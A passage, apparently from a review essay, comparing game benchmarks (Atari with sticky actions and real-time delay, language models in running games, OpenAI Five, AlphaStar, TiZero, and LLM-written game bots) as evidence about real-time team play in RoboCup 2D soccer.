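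Playing time seems to explain little of this gap. People set the records over several hours, while researchers usually stopped the programs after 30 minutes, but removing that limit raised Rainbow's median only from 2.6% to 2.8%. In most games, it was a much weaker player. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) made the same objection after Agent57, and *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which a program matches or beats the world record.

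### Learning from less play

Agent57 also needed an enormous amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares it with a successor called MEME:

| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,094 | 252,890 | 41,049 |
| Asterix | 2,778 | 763,477 | 861,781 |
| Beam Rider | 2,057 | 283,845 | 68,535 |
| Boxing | 97.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

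At normal speed, 90 billion frames of play would take about 47 years, and 200 million would take about 39 days. MEME learned much faster, but its scores in Alien and Beam Rider were still well below Agent57's final scores.

A stricter test, Atari 100k, covers 26 games and allows 100,000 decisions in each, or just under two hours of play. A program called BBF reached roughly the tester's level on it in 2023. Now that programs have matched or beaten the tester at both lengths, researchers can no longer learn much about a new method from a good score in the paused emulator. Some Atari research from 2024 to 2026 instead examines what happens when the game keeps running.

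### Stacked frames and sticky actions

DQN receives its four most recent images because a single image of *Pong* doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The four images, one per decision, span 12 frames, or a fifth of a second, which is enough to work out the ball's direction and speed. The Atari 2600 drew some objects only on every other frame, so programs commonly merge two successive frames to keep those objects from vanishing.

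Stacking four images works because most of what matters in these games is on the screen. It would not help a soccer player find an opponent it last saw a second ago, because none of the four images would still show that opponent. The player would need a longer memory, such as a RoboCup player's world model or the recurrent network in Agent57.

Another weakness of the emulator as a test was that a program could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, because every game started from the same position and the same actions always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

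Machado and colleagues solved this with *sticky actions*. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence that changes action 20 times would have only a 0.3% chance of running exactly as planned.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
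| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN's scores barely changed with sticky actions, which is good evidence that it responds to the screen instead of replaying a memorized sequence of moves. However, sticky actions don't test real-time play. They delay a new action by a third of a frame on average, and the game still waits for the program to choose.

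### When the game keeps running

If an Atari game ran in real time at 60 frames a second, a program that took 100 milliseconds to decide (the length of a RoboCup cycle) would fall six frames behind, or one and a half decisions at four frames per decision. The standard emulator pauses until the program acts, so the program could take an hour over each decision and get the same score.

*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) defines a real-time version in which the game takes a default action, usually doing nothing, whenever the program has not submitted one in time. In the simplest case, choosing an action always takes exactly one step. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this is equivalent to a game that waits but carries out each action one step late. The program then has to consider both the current state and its previous action, which the game has not yet carried out.

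Longer delays make this harder. With 18 actions and a delay of five decisions, the pending actions can form about 1.9 million combinations. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) trained programs on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays clearly lowered scores in five games, while the results for *Ms. Pac-Man* were mixed. The programs knew which actions were pending, but had to learn to predict the situation in which the next one would take effect.

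Firoiu and colleagues then gave a program a separate network for making that prediction, and tested it on *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fighting game. They delayed the program's reactions to make the contest with people fair, and AlphaStar in StarCraft II and OpenAI Five in Dota 2 had reaction limits for the same reason. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the program with the prediction network won three of eight games against a professional ranked 41st in the world. A program without it lost all six of its games, despite training for longer. A version that predicted nine steps ahead was too slow to keep up with the game.

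A slow network can't choose an action for every frame, and the actions it does choose are based on old screens. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) analyse these two separate problems mathematically in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*. If a network needs six frames per decision, a single copy can act only once every six frames, and the default action fills the other five. Six copies that start one frame apart can supply an action for every frame, but each action is still based on a screen that is six frames old.

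More hardware can therefore eliminate inaction but not delay. In the worst-case formula, the loss from delay depends on 1 − *p*ᵏ, where *k* is the delay in frames and *p* is the probability of the most likely next state when the game is least predictable. With a six-frame delay, 1 − *p*ᵏ is about 6% if *p* is 0.99 and 47% if *p* is 0.9.

Riemer and colleagues tested networks of up to a billion parameters on three Atari games that ran at 60 frames a second without pausing. In *Krull*, which is fairly predictable, staggered copies of large networks still beat the human score. They did much worse in *Boxing*, where the opponent moves unpredictably. Soccer is probably closer to *Boxing*, since a player has to anticipate 21 others.

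The number of layers in a network affects its delay. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) point out in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that if every layer takes one frame to compute, a ten-layer network responds to a screen that is ten frames old. A network with fewer layers responds sooner but can represent less. The researchers added connections that let newer information skip layers, which worked well on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

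### A robot at the joystick

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Keen Technologies, describes a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films a small screen. The games run on the Arcade Learning Environment inside a small modern computer, not on an original console, and they keep running while the system chooses an action. A change on the screen takes about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, to produce a movement of the joystick, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

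The robot improved at all six games it tried, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, with five and a half hours of practice on each, which is less than 1% of the usual 200 million frames. The experiment shows that a program can learn under these conditions. It had no matching run in the paused emulator, however, so it doesn't show how many points the robot lost because of the delay.

Javed and colleagues also moved the trained programs to a second robot of the same design, and scores fell in every game. In *Pong*, the paddle went the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. More practice on the new robot improved scores in both games where they tried it. So a program that has adapted to a long delay can still depend on the delay's exact timing.

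### Language models under a running clock

A small network like DQN's can choose an action in a few milliseconds on modern hardware, so pausing the game gives it little advantage. A language model that reasons before it acts may take many seconds. *AutoPILOT* (2026) notes that most game-playing systems of this kind still pause the game while the model responds.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, measured how much this matters with 100 short games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. They ran the same games at different speeds with GPT-6 Astra:

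| Condition | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 9% |
| Normal speed, model may write and run code | 31% |
| Slowed 64 times | 57% |
| Paused while the model decides | 75% |

Slowing the game by a factor of 64 turns a ten-second response into a delay of about 0.16 seconds of game time, roughly a fast human reaction. Most of the failures at normal speed were therefore due to slow responses rather than misunderstanding the task. Longer reasoning raised Astra's pass rate from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that don't require real-time play, but only from 8% to 9% on the originals.

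A slow model can lose to a much weaker but faster one when the game doesn't wait. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Nineteen seconds is about 1,140 frames at Atari's frame rate, or 190 cycles in a RoboCup match.

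The fastest model tested scored only 7.4, so speed alone was not enough. Pan and colleagues raised Jev's average to 24.2 by having GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's mistakes between games and write instructions for it. RoboCup teams divide the work similarly, with people preparing tactics before the match and fast programs applying them.

Two models can also work at the same time, with a fast one acting while it reads the slow one's unfinished reasoning. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on three games, including one based on Atari's *Freeway*, in which the player crosses a busy road. The paper measured time in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. Cutting the allowance from 32,000 tokens per game step to 4,000 lowered the pair's score from 0.90 to 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the score of a single model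 that planned at length from 0.92 to 0.05.

These systems all rely on models that learned to reason without a clock. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on *Frogger* and *Snake* while the games kept running. When they cut the time per step from 400 tokens to 50, a model trained on paused games lost at least 97% of its reward. Their model lost 18% on tasks like those in training and 31% on a new kind of task. In *Snake*, these changes to training raised the score at the fastest speed:

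| Training | Score on familiar tasks |
|---|---|
| Game pauses | 0.02 |
| Game keeps running | 0.55 |
| Model also sees new positions while it reasons | 0.60 |
| Game also starts slow and speeds up during training | 0.85 |

The slow start had the second-largest effect, after the running clock. It resembles the easier early games that helped MARLadona's soccer players learn. However, both games Schneider and colleagues used are simple, and the model had only four billion parameters.

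Delay hurts more in some games than in others. *OmniGameArena* (2026) paused three games while a model responded, then let the game run for as long as the response had taken before carrying out the action. Only GPT-5.5 did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed about the same, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved. In StarCraft, *Orak* (2025) found that the effect of delay depended on the difficulty setting. Three older models, which took 20 to 99 seconds per step, scored zero on the hard setting when the game no longer paused for them, but GPT-4o still got a perfect score on the easy setting.

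A model can also get around the problem by writing code. Astra's improvement from 9% to 31% came from scripts that monitored the screen and acted between its responses. In the keyboard game, one script found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. In AutoPILOT, the model likewise writes small control programs during play and steps in when something needs its attention. The model does the slow planning while ordinary code responds in time, so the score measures the model and the code together.

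### No teammates and few real opponents

The standard Atari tests have one player, so the program never has to coordinate with anyone. Most opponents are part of the game and follow fixed rules. The computer's paddle in *Pong* doesn't change its play when it loses, so a learner that finds a weakness can keep using it. Nothing in the game searches for the learner's weaknesses the way the adversaries did with KataGo.

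Mozgovoy, Preuss and Bidarra (2021) observe in *Team Sports for Game AI Benchmarking Revisited* that most of the Atari games soon proved fairly easy for deep reinforcement learning. They recommend team sports instead, partly because other kinds of game lack or play down teamwork and frequent replanning. The point about teamwork clearly applies to Atari. Replanning is a weaker distinction, because a *Frogger* player also has to change route whenever traffic closes a gap.

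An Atari game that keeps running can therefore test the real-time half of Michael and Obst's claim, but not the teamwork half. Wen and colleagues come a little closer to testing both with a version of *Overcooked* in which the model prepares meals with a partner that keeps moving while the model thinks. The partner follows a script, though, so only one of the two cooks is an AI model.

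## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Google Research Football: the demands combined

Michael and Obst suggested that AI still had a long way to go on team tasks under uncertainty. Two years later, in April 2019, five AI players beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. That October, a program called AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in StarCraft II, a real-time war game with hidden information. Mozgovoy and colleagues wrote that most researchers had expected such a result to take years.

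The forecast was clearly too pessimistic about games like Dota 2. The implications for RoboCup 2D are less clear, because the Dota 2 players shared nearly everything they saw and AlphaStar had no teammates. Google Research Football, also from 2019, has teams of eleven, but each player receives everyone else's position.

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the champions. In StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and an army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) explains how DeepMind trained AlphaStar. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that learned to play the full eleven-a-side version of Google Research Football.

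| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | TiZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One copy of a network per hero | One network for a whole army | One network for ten players, with a scripted goalkeeper |
| What each controller sees | Whatever any teammate sees | Whatever its own units see | All players and the ball |
| Delay | 167–267 ms | 110 ms, plus about 370 ms between looks | None, because the game waits |
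| Training | 10 months on up to 1,536 graphics processors, plus other machines | 971,000 human games, then 44 days on 384 specialised chips | 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards |
| Strongest result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Ranked above 99.8% of players | Won 85% of matches against other programs |

### OpenAI Five: separate players with a shared view

Each Dota 2 player controls one character, called a hero, in a match that lasts about 45 minutes. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per match. It had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero.

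Each of the five copies of the network had its own memory and chose its own actions. But in Dota 2, players see whatever their teammates see, so the copies' inputs differed only in small ways, such as the terrain around each hero and that hero's previous action. Berner and colleagues gave the copies a way to share even these differences. At every step, the system compared a quarter of the processed input across all five copies, kept the largest value in each position and passed the result to every copy.

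A shared view like this would have kept the two defenders in the earlier example from contradicting each other, but RoboCup's rules forbid it.

The heroes still had to learn to work together. Berner and colleagues trained small networks to predict, from each copy's memory, whether its hero would help destroy a particular enemy building. In the first game against the champions, these networks often correctly predicted a joint attack by all five heroes. When they predicted that one or two heroes would not take part, the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere.

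OpenAI Five also had to deal with credit assignment, which caused trouble for the R2D-RL soccer learners. Besides a reward for winning, heroes received smaller ones for things like collecting gold and damaging buildings. A setting called *team spirit*, τ, controlled how far they shared these rewards:

*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward that hero *i* earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average and *r*ᵢ is the reward it receives. If one hero earns 1 point and the others earn nothing, a team spirit of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 points and each teammate 0.06. With a team spirit of 1, all five receive 0.2 points.

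OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training. In shorter experiments, agents early in training learned fastest with no reward sharing, probably because each hero could tell more easily which of its own actions had led to a reward. The R2D-RL players shared every reward equally from the start, so increasing the sharing gradually might help them. A version of OpenAI Five that received a reward only for the final result, without the smaller rewards, learned more slowly but still became good enough to beat a simple hand-written program consistently.

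Soccer researchers would find the amount of training much harder to copy. Over ten months, OpenAI changed the network, the training process or the version of the game more than twenty times without restarting training. It then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun needed about a fifth of the computation and won more than 98% of its games against the original. Judging by its batch size and number of updates, Rerun trained on roughly 1.8 trillion steps of play, or more than 7,000 years at normal speed. That is nearly 60,000 times the 30 million steps in an R2D-RL run.

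OpenAI Five reacted to new events in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds typical of people in controlled tests. It also received all the visible information at every step, whereas a person has to click on different parts of the map and open menus to find it. Its speed gave it an advantage, but not an overwhelming one.

The matches left out part of the normal game. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and OpenAI removed items that let one player control several units. Hand-written code bought items and set the order in which heroes improved their abilities. The limit on heroes may not have been essential, since early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower. However, Berner and colleagues did not train that version to champion level.

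OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams at a major tournament in August 2018, then won two games against the champions, OG, eight months later. Two wins are limited evidence, so OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This counts as wins the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, but without them its win rate is 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against OpenAI Five, so at least one team beat it more than once. Four days of public games are also a much less thorough search for weaknesses than the automated attacks on KataGo.

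### AlphaStar: hidden information without teammates

AlphaStar played one-on-one matches, and a single network directed its entire army, so its units never had to coordinate from separate views. "Multi-agent" in the paper's title refers to the many versions of AlphaStar that trained against each other. A large army still makes StarCraft hard, because each action specifies a command, the units that carry it out and a target. This gives about 10²⁶ possibilities at each step.

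Enemy units appear only when AlphaStar's own units can see them, so it has to scout and remember what it finds. During training, the critic, the network that estimated who was winning, also received the opponent's observations. In a test against fixed opponents, this raised AlphaStar's average win rate from 22% to 82%. In R2D-RL, MAPPO's critic received the full state with no clear benefit, but AlphaStar's result suggests the idea deserves a longer trial in soccer.

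Earlier StarCraft programs had relied on superhuman abilities, such as taking tens of thousands of actions a minute. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. Each time AlphaStar looked at the game, it also had to decide when to look again, and it saw nothing in between. A professional player approved these conditions. In tests, raising the limit on actions made AlphaStar weaker, possibly because it spent more of its training on the details of small battles and less on learning different strategies.

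AlphaStar started by imitating players in the top 22%, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues also used human games during later training to keep it from settling on too few strategies. In a smaller experiment, a version that used human games this way reached an Elo rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for one that used none. RoboCup 2D has no human experts to imitate, but recordings of strong hand-written teams might serve the same purpose.

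After the imitation stage, twelve versions of AlphaStar trained together in what DeepMind called a league. Three of them, the main agents, were meant to beat everyone. They played half of their games against past members of the league, and met difficult opponents more often. TiZero later used one form of this rule, in which the chance of choosing an opponent is proportional to (1 − *x*)², where *x* is the agent's win rate against it. An opponent the agent beats half the time is 25 times as likely to come up as one it beats 90% of the time.

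The other nine versions, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. They served a similar purpose to the adversaries that later beat KataGo, except that AlphaStar could learn from its defeats during training. In a smaller test, adding exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar through anonymous accounts on the game's official European server, which had about 90,000 ranked players. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of them, which left about 180 players ahead of it, so the result was less decisive than OpenAI Five's. Opponents also had little chance to study AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot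 some of its weaknesses.

Another game from the same period, Capture the Flag in the first-person shooter *Quake III Arena*, comes closer to testing teammates with separate views, because each player sees the game from its own position, as in RoboCup. Vinyals and colleagues mention programs that reached human level at it. Separate views alone therefore don't prevent programs from working as a team, though the teams were much smaller than in soccer.

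### Google Research Football: full teams that see everything

On the surface, Google Research Football closely resembles RoboCup 2D. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) describes an eleven-a-side game with fouls, offside and players who get tired. A match has 3,000 steps, each lasting a tenth of a second, the same as a RoboCup cycle. Programs choose from 19 commands, such as running in one of eight directions, sprinting, shooting or making a long pass. The commands take no numbers, so a program cannot set the exact angle and power of a kick as it can in RoboCup.

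In Google Research Football, a program by default controls one player at a time while simple rules move its teammates. Kurach and colleagues tried adding a command for switching players on defence, but removed it because programs used it to hand control back to the built-in rules. A public competition in 2020 used the one-player format and drew more than 1,000 teams, far more than enter RoboCup 2D. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the winner, WeKick, controlled the player with the ball or, when defending, the nearest defender. A program can therefore win in this format without coordinating a whole team.

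TiZero controls all ten outfield players, each of which chooses its own action. Lin and colleagues call this decentralised control, but the players share much more than those on a RoboCup team do. Their input covers the ball and everyone on the field. The network processes this input and its memory of earlier steps once for the whole team, then adds each player's identity to choose that player's action.

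To help TiZero learn even though goals were rare, Lin and colleagues set up ten levels of difficulty. Matches at the easiest level had weak opponents and started with the ball close to the opponents' goal. TiZero moved up a level whenever its results were good enough. It also earned small rewards for useful play, such as 0.05 points for a successful pass before a goal and 0.0001 for each step with the ball. Keeping the ball for an entire match would earn 0.3 points, compared with 1 for a goal.

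TiZero's learning algorithm is a version of MAPPO with a different limit on each update. MAPPO limits how much each player's policy can change, but small changes compound across a team. With a limit of 20%, all ten players could become 10% more likely to repeat their last action, which would make that combination of actions 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely. TiZero instead limits how much the probability of the whole combination can change. Lin and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as MAPPO in simpler games, but that comparison doesn't show how much it helped in football.

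The next table compares TiZero with other systems. TiKick learned to control the whole team by imitating games played by WeKick.

| System | Won | Drew | Lost | Average goal difference | Passes per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0% | 8.5% | 6.5% | +2.27 | 19.2 |
| TiKick | 54.3% | 22.2% | 23.5% | +0.71 | 7.0 |
| WeKick | 26.8% | 29.0% | 44.2% | −0.47 | 5.3 |
| Built-in opponent, hard setting | 15.6% | 24.8% | 59.6% | −1.06 | 11.5 |

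The number of passes suggests that TiZero did not win just by having one player dribble past everyone. It ranked first on a public leaderboard in October 2022, winning 95.8% of its matches. But all its opponents were programs, so these results don't show how it would do against good human players.

*Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) still counts TiZero and *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023) among the best methods, and reports a win rate above 94% for the latter. This figure and TiZero's don't show which system is stronger unless both faced the same opponents. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) notes that the field had no standard settings or measures for games with several controlled players.

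TiZero also makes mistakes that a human player would easily notice. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) describes situations in which it passes to teammates who are clearly offside, even though its input marks players who may be offside. The paper also describes a situation in which the player with the ball sprints back and forth for no apparent reason.

### What full information changes

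In Google Research Football, all ten outfield players can calculate the same distances to a loose ball and agree on who is nearest, even if the difference is only a few centimetres. RoboCup players can't rely on this, because their estimates differ.

The same applies to more complicated plans. If every player sees the full state, each can work out the best combination of actions for the team and carry out its own part. Against a fixed opponent, the team's problem is then in the same complexity class as the problem of a single agent that sees everything. TiZero took 45 days to train, so the problem is still hard in practice. TiZero shows that players can learn eleven-a-side tactics without demonstrations, but it is weak evidence that they could do so from separate, incomplete views.

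Other differences between Google Research Football and R2D-RL make it hard to tell how much the sensing matters. Both wait for each action, so they don't differ in time pressure, but Google Research Football is faster to simulate. Kurach and colleagues ran about 140 million steps a day on a six-core computer, while the fastest sampling rate that Qin and colleagues report for R2D-RL works out at about 37 million a day on different hardware. TiZero also had a far larger training budget than the R2D-RL teams. Either the faster simulation or the larger budget could help explain why TiZero does so well while the R2D-RL teams lose heavily to HELIOS-base.

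Researchers could directly measure the effect of limited sensing by retraining TiZero in Google Research Football with everything outside each player's field of view hidden. If it still learned to play well, the players' separate views would be a less likely explanation for the failures in RoboCup.

Lin and colleagues prefer Google Research Football for a different reason. They say the RoboCup simulator emphasises low-level control of a player's joints. This is true of the 3D league, which Kurach and colleagues had named specifically, but players in the 2D league have no joints.

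### Programs written by language models

Language models can also take part in these games by writing a program, or bot, that plays for them. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models an hour each to write a bot for *StarCraft: Brood War*, the predecessor of StarCraft II. Each model started with a bot that only gathered resources. The models could read the code of three demonstration bots, play practice games and study the logs, but could not use the internet.

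Each model did this five times. Each finished bot then played 18 games against each of ten competitive bots written by people and the three demonstration bots. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but it won only 7% of its games (about 19 out of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 won between 37% and 39% of their games overall. These scores overstate how well they played, since a bot that always beat the three demonstration bots and won no other games would score 23%.

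The number of practice games against the seven strongest opponents was the best predictor of a model's score. GPT-6 Astra began playing them early in the hour, while its bot was still losing. That practice may not have caused its success, because a better programmer may also be better at choosing what to practise. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37% while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

The language model takes no part in the tournament games. Once the model's hour is up, the bot has to scout, build and fight using only the rules the model has written. A bot may lose because of a poor strategy, a programming error or too little testing. The benchmark therefore measures the model's programming and preparation, not how well it would respond to a surprise attack or whether it could decide quickly enough to play in real time.

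Correlations with other tests support this interpretation. Scores in StarSkirmish rise with scores on olympiad programming problems but correlate only weakly (0.26) with a general index of AI ability. Both comparisons are rough because they cover only nine models.

The 7% figure also depends on the time limit. Describing the first version in *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) wrote that the best models now benefit significantly from working for more than an hour. The result cannot be compared with AlphaStar's, because the two played different games and AlphaStar faced people.

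The Stratix Cup, organised by LayerLens in June 2026, applied the same idea to soccer. According to LayerLens' *Under the Hood* (2026), each model had 180 seconds to write a Python program controlling all eleven of its players. RoboCup forbids this kind of central control. The program then played two halves of two and a half minutes each without further help. According to LayerLens' *stratix cup season 1*, models could test their programs against a team that kept possession and another that pressed high up the field. They could also leave themselves notes for the next round.

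Sixteen models took part in the Stratix Cup, and Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 in the final. LayerLens' *Stratix Cup Season 1 Semifinals and Final* reports that the only goal came in the 90th minute on the match clock. As in RoboCup, a single 1–0 win is weak evidence that one program is better than the other.

Practice results did not reliably predict match results either. In LayerLens' *Matchday 1 Recap*, preparation matched the result in only one of seven decisive matches, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won despite having the worst practice results in the tournament. Replaying each match hundreds of times would show whether the practice games were misleading or the match results were mostly luck.

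An earlier project, *LLCoach* (2024), also used language models before play began, in this case to plan for physical soccer robots. One model analyzed video of RoboCup matches and proposed plans, which the system then refined into instructions for several robots.

Contests like these can reveal faults that ordinary programming tests miss. Peng, Wang and Wu (2026) had language models write programs for several competitive games, and found notable differences between the models' coding benchmark scores and how well their programs played. Models can also use the results to improve. In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, a language model writes a new bot in each round and adds it to a growing group of opponents. This resembles AlphaStar's league, except that each new member is a program people can read.
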